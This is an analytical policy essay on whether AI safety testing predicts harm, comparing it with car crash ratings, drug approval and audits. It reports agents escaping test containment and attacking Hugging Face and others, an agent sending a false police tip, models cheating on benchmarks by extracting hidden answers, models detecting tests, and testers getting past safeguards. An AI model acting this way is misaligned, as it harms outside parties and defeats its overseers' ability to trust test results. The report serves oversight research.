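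In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with misleading instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these had led to engineering changes.

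Anthropic gave a similar account the same month, saying that testers from both governments had found ways around its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It said one attack, which disguised harmful requests by encoding them, had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

The two companies chose which findings to disclose, and both wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works. Still, they admitted to specific failures, and the repairs they described are plausible. Developers can make repairs far faster than car makers. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, a new safeguard can protect every conversation within days, whereas a better car design spreads only as people replace their cars. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, because people can keep running the old version.

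GAO, which also audited NHTSA's crash ratings, has produced more independent evidence about safeguards. In spring 2026 its investigators tested the versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that ordinary customers use. They did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, so no developer could prepare a special version for the test.

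MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the four models to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from every model in under 12 hours. They used the answers to assemble plans, which GAO judged largely viable after consulting experts.

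The tests show that a determined user could defeat each model's safeguards at least once. GAO ran only one test on each model, which it agreed was too few to compare the developers' safeguards. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't show how much the models added to what a person could have found without them.

All four developers responded by describing their work to strengthen safeguards. They may have planned that work already, so this is weaker evidence than the 2025 cases that government findings lead to changes.

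No study has yet measured whether government testing of AI models reduces harm. Testing has led developers to fix some weaknesses, but those fixes don't show that anyone would have exploited them. To measure the effect on harm, researchers would need records of harm, and they would need to know which models governments had tested and the results. In the United States, much of that information is now secret.

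### Break-ins during the tests

Unlike a car crash test in a closed building, tests of AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) can harm outsiders. To find out whether an agent can hack, testers give it software tools and a target, and try to keep it inside a closed network. In July 2026 the public learned that this containment had failed at two of the leading developers.

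OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

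On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. A week later Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

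Government testers have had trouble too. In August the UK institute announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code, according to Reporter.gr. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation. Mint lists an Australian government website among the systems that models reportedly targeted during testing.

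Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports an incident that did not involve hacking, in which Claude tried to submit a police tip about an unsolved murder during a test, though it had no real information about the case. The Associated Press reported that an AI agent had actually sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

People in clinical trials also face risks, but they agree to take part and doctors monitor them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

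Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in August. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. These pauses protected outsiders from further accidents but also interrupted some of the testing meant to find dangerous abilities.

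In October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The public record now depends largely on what companies and victims choose to disclose, so officials will be able to count incidents more reliably if developers comply.

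## Whether AI test results predict harm in use

Kahane could check crash scores against deaths because NHTSA kept records of fatal crashes and the cars involved. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so nobody knows whether the models that do best in safety tests cause the least harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems.

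The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how models behave in use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Scores can still be useful despite such failures, just as crash ratings are useful even though people die in five-star cars. More worryingly, the report also describes error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones.

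### What a validation study would need

A study like those of crash ratings would need test scores for many models, a count of harmful incidents for each, and a measure of how much people used each one. It would also have to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its users. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw incident counts mix three things:

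recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose model A has 100 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and model B has 40 in 200 million. B has fewer incidents but twice as many per conversation. If journalists are twice as likely to report an incident involving B, the true rates are equal.

Even an accurate incident rate depends partly on who uses the model, just as the Corvette's death rate depended partly on its drivers. People who want help with a cyberattack, for example, will look for a model that seldom refuses. There are also few frontier models to compare. With ten, the correlation between test scores and incident rates would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

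Kahane removed most of the differences between drivers by comparing two cars in the same head-on collision. No ordinary event exposes two AI models to the same danger at the same moment. Someone who puts the same request to two models comes closer, but may have tried the second because the first refused, and may already have learned something from the first. The closest comparisons are these:

- A tester gives two models the same recorded conversation and compares their next replies. The user's behaviour is then identical, but nobody acts on the replies.
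- A developer compares the same customers before and after it replaces one model with another, much as car researchers follow a model through a redesign. Customers may start using the new model for different things.
- A developer assigns customers to two models at random. This would be the best design, but serious harm may be too rare to show a difference, and nobody could justify giving people a model suspected of being dangerous.
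- Researchers give randomly chosen volunteers access to AI models and measure how well they do at a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

The closest thing to a validation study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers settled their final forecasts after OpenAI had released all four models, but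 they settled those for the latest, GPT-5.4, before looking at its post-release results.

They compared these forecasts with a standard safety test made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the standard test correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation was right 92 percent of the time. The standard test is of a common kind and did poorly, but developers use such prompts mainly to find failures, not to forecast how often they will occur. The comparison also covers only prohibited content, for which the test existed.

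The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly better overall. Across 60 forecasts for three models, its predicted rates and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the actual rates too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

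The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

OpenAI graded its own models, and the data exclude business customers. The study also measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone was harmed, so it tests only whether scores predict what models write in use.

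### A laboratory trial with novices

By 2025 the leading AI models were outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, which suggested that they could give dangerous help in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models also help beginners in a real laboratory.

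The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

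| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not estimate AI's effect on completing them precisely. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the low rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

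Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how much AI helps beginners, because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle the equipment.

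The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not give novices a very large advantage in mid-2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and people with some training might get more out of them. The trial also can't show whether the tests rank models correctly, because participants could use several models. To find out, researchers would have to give each group a different model and see whether the models with higher scores helped more.

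### One model, several scores

NHTSA specifies the speed, the wall and the dummies for its crash test so that anyone can repeat it. AI evaluations have fewer agreed conditions, and the same model can get very different results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which also publishes the test, reports two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. Most of the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. The two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but at the highest setting it still scored 62.7 percent with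 the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the other.

ARC Prize regards both results as valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Someone predicting harm may care more about the second, since those features are also available in use. It is an easy mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

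Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
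| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or breaks a task's rules. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The cheating may be more relevant to safety than the time horizon, because a model that breaks a test's rules may also break a user's.

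The test itself can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 programming problems, chosen because a model often failed them. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is therefore flawed. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

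OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied answers from the projects' histories. These benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions.

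### Models that recognise a test

A sound test may still mislead if a model recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models records of both and asked questions such as whether the exchange came from an evaluation. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors.

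Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 raised the possibility of being tested without being asked. In tests of whether the model follows its developer's intentions, its reasoning included a statement that it was in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 percent in real conversations. When asked directly, the model correctly labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of standard tests, but it also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". The simulated conversations produced rates much closer to those in real use.

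It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say someone is testing them. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with this recognition. In at least one assessment, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation.

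An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection into the cars' software, where researchers later found it. But an AI model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and it may contain no readable instruction to do so. A regulator that had to prove intent might therefore have no case against the developer, even if the test result was just as misleading.

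A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no real consequences. A car maker, by contrast, would install a defeat device only to get a better test result.

### How much a clean result can rule out

A test can also miss a failure because the failure is rare. Suppose that a model fails in a share p of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

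(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. If the test had 100 independent runs, Astra's result would be a great improvement, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

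*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety tests still have value despite such limits. A developer can calculate in advance how many test runs a claim requires, and public benchmarks could already be large enough to test for common kinds of harm. Rare disasters are much harder to test for. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure.

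The formula also assumes that the test runs are typical of real use. A model could handle thousands of ordinary requests safely and still fail when someone keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that merely putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

NHTSA can learn a lot from crashing a single car because sensors in the dummies measure how close the crash came to causing a serious injury. An AI test that records only whether the model failed doesn't show how close it came to failing, so testers need many more runs to learn anything about rare events.

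### What incident reports record

Reports of actual harm could eventually show whether the tests are right, but the laws that require such reports cover only a narrow set of events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office.

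California requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of event:

- death or injury resulting from the theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it

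The developer has 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, since it injured nobody and happened during a test.

These laws also do little for outside researchers. Mengesha and colleagues found that California and New York don't require public disclosure of the reports, and that the EU requires no one to combine or publish them. Elsewhere there are few rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, and 78 of them record no rule. Most of the existing rules omit what triggers a report, the deadline, or both.

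Researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents, compiled largely from news stories. The best known, the AI Incident Database, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and reports can appear months after an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading such counts can be. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 cases for 2024 but between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries. Six were about individuals and three were reports of safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which describe many cases at once. One of these is based on a warning from the American Psychological Association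 about chatbots on Character.AI, an AI companion service.

A better count of harms would still have to be divided by a measure of use. American researchers can divide deaths by the number of registered cars, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on how much people use the systems either don't exist or aren't public.

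## What each kind of testing regime would need in order to work for AI

People who propose a testing regime for AI mostly argue from other products, because there are no good records of the harm AI causes. Some want published ratings like those for cars, some want an agency like the FDA, and others want independent auditors. Each approach depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

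### Published ratings

A rating programme is the easiest regime to start. It needs no new legal powers, doesn't keep useful models off the market, and can set a standard that most models fail. When IIHS set such a standard with its small-overlap test, makers redesigned many cars, though no law required it. AI developers also compete for customers, and they can strengthen a safeguard in days. OpenAI has made part of this case, saying in a statement that public reporting from independent assessments could give people "a clearer view of how labs are evaluating and managing those risks" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

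Crash ratings appeal to buyers because they will be sitting in the car. Businesses that use AI face some risks of the same kind, since an agent may delete their files or leak their customers' data, and ratings of those risks could well affect sales. But governments test mainly for harm to strangers. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, its other customers suffer no more than everyone else. The most that a purely self-interested customer would pay for a safer model is:

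extra price = expected harm avoided × share of that harm the customer would bear

Suppose the safer model avoids $100,000 of expected harm a year, and the customer would bear 2 percent of that harm. The customer would pay at most $2,000 a year extra for the safer model, even though it would be worth $100,000 a year to everyone together. Car buyers have the same incentive when they choose a heavy car that protects them and endangers others.

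Ratings of safeguards can also help someone planning a cyberattack find the model that is easiest to misuse, a risk that crash ratings for cars don't carry. A tester could publish only whether a model passed, or withhold the rating until the developer has fixed the weakness, but either would reduce the pressure on the developer.

Euro NCAP partly addresses harm to others by counting pedestrian protection towards a car's overall stars, so a maker can't earn five stars by protecting only the people inside. An AI rating could similarly combine reliability, which customers want, with resistance to misuse. This would work only if a high reliability score couldn't make up for weak safeguards.

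Large business customers may care more about safety than individuals do, because they have reputations to protect and courts might hold them liable. Liability makes customers bear more of the harm and gives insurers a reason to demand tests. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an early example. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV.

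Boiler explosions were well suited to insurance because they happened often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and each one did limited damage. AI insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices. They would also have little reason to care how far the losses from a catastrophe exceeded their capital, because they would be bankrupt either way.

Governments are a more promising source of pressure because they are supposed to care about harm to everyone. A government could refuse to buy models that had not passed a test, without forbidding anyone else to use them. Its influence would depend on how much developers want its business, and some agencies may want the abilities that make a model dangerous. None of the studies of cars, drugs or household products measures the effect of government purchasing alone.

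### Approval before release

The case for requiring approval before release is stronger where one mistake could be disastrous. A car that does badly in a crash test can stay on sale for a while without causing many deaths, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic might do all its damage before anyone publishes a rating. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm. Review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe before the public uses it. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that developers have already broken voluntary commitments.

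*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examines what the FDA's methods could offer for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Stein and Dunlop discussed the idea with Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?*, including where the comparison with drugs fails. They favour approval gates, at which a developer would have to show that its model was safe before going further.

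AI Now, an American institute that is often critical of technology companies, is more doubtful. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws lessons from the agency but does not treat it as "a road map", and describes compulsory review before sale as a distant prospect. In an earlier summary, AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA's approach fits particular applications best, because an authority can test whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use. Applying it to a foundation model might be intractable.

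A drug trial has an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether it has succeeded. Testers of a program that reads X-rays can similarly count the tumours it finds and misses, but a general-purpose model has no comparable endpoint. AI Now suggests that the FDA's flexibility about endpoints could help, since the agency accepts different evidence for different diseases. An AI authority might, for example, require a trial to test whether beginners do better at a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. But one such trial, with 153 novices, took eight weeks and still could not measure the effect precisely.

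The authority would also have to measure benefits, because otherwise it would have no basis for deciding how much risk to accept. The FDA can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill, because it knows what each is for. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* points out that AI policy has focused on risk and paid too little attention to whether the systems work.

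The formula for how strict drug approval should be illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones as well as a typical drug trial distinguishes useless drugs from working ones. The best standard then depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one:

| Harm from approving a dangerous model (blocking a safe one = 1) | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
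|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 18% |

People who disagree about AI risk could easily differ by more than a factor of 100 on the first number, so they would disagree about approval even if they agreed on every test result.

The product itself is hard to define, because a model's abilities depend on the tools and software around it. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build the application, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval. A model can also harm people who never used it, for example by helping someone write a malicious program that spreads, whereas a drug's side effects mostly affect the patient who takes it.

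### Delay, updates and use before release

Delay is a serious objection because AI changes faster than drugs do. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that pace, if an AI review took ten months, as a drug review can, Anthropic would make about as much progress during the review as it used to make in 20 months.

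AI tests don't need to take that long. Some outside evaluators have had no time with a model before its release, while others have had more than 20 working days. The secret American framework allows 30 days. A longer period lets evaluators design tests for a particular model and repeat those that go wrong, but it also makes customers wait longer. How much they lose by waiting depends on what they can use in the meantime. Most AI customers could keep using the previous model, as heart patients could use earlier stents while new ones were tested. Delay would do more harm if defenders needed the new model to find security flaws before attackers did.

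An approved model may also change after release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests repeating tests after significant changes, such as new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) or options for customers to train the model further. A new agent program from another company may also bring out abilities that the original test missed. An authority would need a rule for which changes are significant. If the rule covered every update, the authority would have too much to test, but a loose rule could repeat the problem of the 737 MAX, which was certified as a version of a much older aircraft.

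Approval before sale cannot prevent harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it or using it privately. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or evade the people in charge of them, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a model could secretly run copies of itself inside the company developing it, or interfere with the training of its successor.

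The drug system addresses this problem because the FDA has controlled clinical trials as well as sales since 1962. An AI authority could likewise require developers to get permission before giving a powerful new model access to the company's internal systems. That would be a much larger intervention than a test before release, and inspectors would need to see what happens inside the company.

The authority must also be able to refuse approval. The European Commission can withdraw a model after release, but that would do little if the developer had already published the model's weights. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore stronger for models with published weights than for those that run only on the developer's computers. The standard for approving them also has to be stricter, because the authority can't grant provisional approval and recall them later.

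### Outside audit

Outside auditors can begin work without a new law and see evidence that developers would not publish. Koivula and Tlaie want the institutions in place before a disaster, and cite a survey in which experts ranked third-party assessment among the most effective ways to reduce AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that outsiders can bring independence and specialised knowledge, but says they can't replace a developer's own safety work.

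The main doubt is whether auditors would report unwelcome findings when doing so could hurt them financially. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small organisations that could come to depend on a single developer. Some of their staff may own shares in the developer from an earlier job there, or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Their positive example, the German inspection body TÜV, also has a weakness, because a modern TÜV company certified PIP's breast implants.

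In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes and recommended dividing the work. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight would audit governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues base this recommendation on the seriousness of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking developers' claims.

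The division is sensible, but no trial has shown that it reduces harm. It also depends on public bodies having enough access and staff, and even the FAA had too few engineers to supervise Boeing.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at his company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

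| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and how well OpenAI monitors its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
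| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose the assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company also approves who is on their teams and which employees they may interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

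Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may, in return, tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will therefore know if something is missing but may not be able to judge how much it matters.

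METR's work at Anthropic shows what this can mean in practice, though Anthropic began that project before Amodei's pledge and describes the two as separate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers speed up.

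CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who should pay outside evaluators, how much access they should get or whom they should report to. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. That removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to return. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

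There is some evidence so far that access doesn't prevent criticism. METR (2026), which had seen unpublished material, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Its original review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. But one critical review doesn't show how evaluators will behave if a developer becomes their main source of income or can choose a more agreeable evaluator.

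Employees also need to feel free to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees could stay quiet for fear of dismissal, as some of the FAA's safety staff did for fear of retribution.

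The Gujarat trial suggests a better arrangement. All developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee from the fund. A second team would repeat a random share of the tests. Repeating AI tests may be easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because the second team could use the same model version and recorded conversations. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can do the work and some tests need rare expertise or security clearance.

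### The case against compulsory testing

Some opponents of compulsory testing take AI risk seriously but doubt that anyone knows enough to write good rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that the risks are poorly understood and that premature regulation "could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress". He thinks research could take decades to mature, so he would let companies adopt rough safety commitments quickly and keep revising them. He accepts that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk.

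The fall in new drugs after the 1962 law supports part of this objection. But companies had been selling many drugs without adequate evidence that they worked, which suggests that someone needs to check the results of voluntary revision. A legislature could address some of Karnofsky's concern by requiring tests in general terms and letting an agency update the methods.

Opponents also expect compulsory tests to protect the largest developers from competition. A fixed cost of $5 million a year would be 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but only 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies also have lawyers who can help shape the rules. Governments can reduce this problem by testing only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. They would have to keep raising the threshold as training costs fall, or the rules would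 cover small developers too.

The third objection is that certification could give false assurance. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said it was very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. If so, an official certificate might persuade customers to trust a model more than the evidence justifies, much as driver-side crash ratings could have misled passengers. Buyers may remember only the certificate even if the tester clearly states what it did not examine.

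Opponents' last objection is that if the United States delays its developers and China does not, the world will get the dangerous models anyway and America will lose its lead. CNBC reports that President Trump intends to leave AI companies largely alone and is unwilling to slow the industry's growth.

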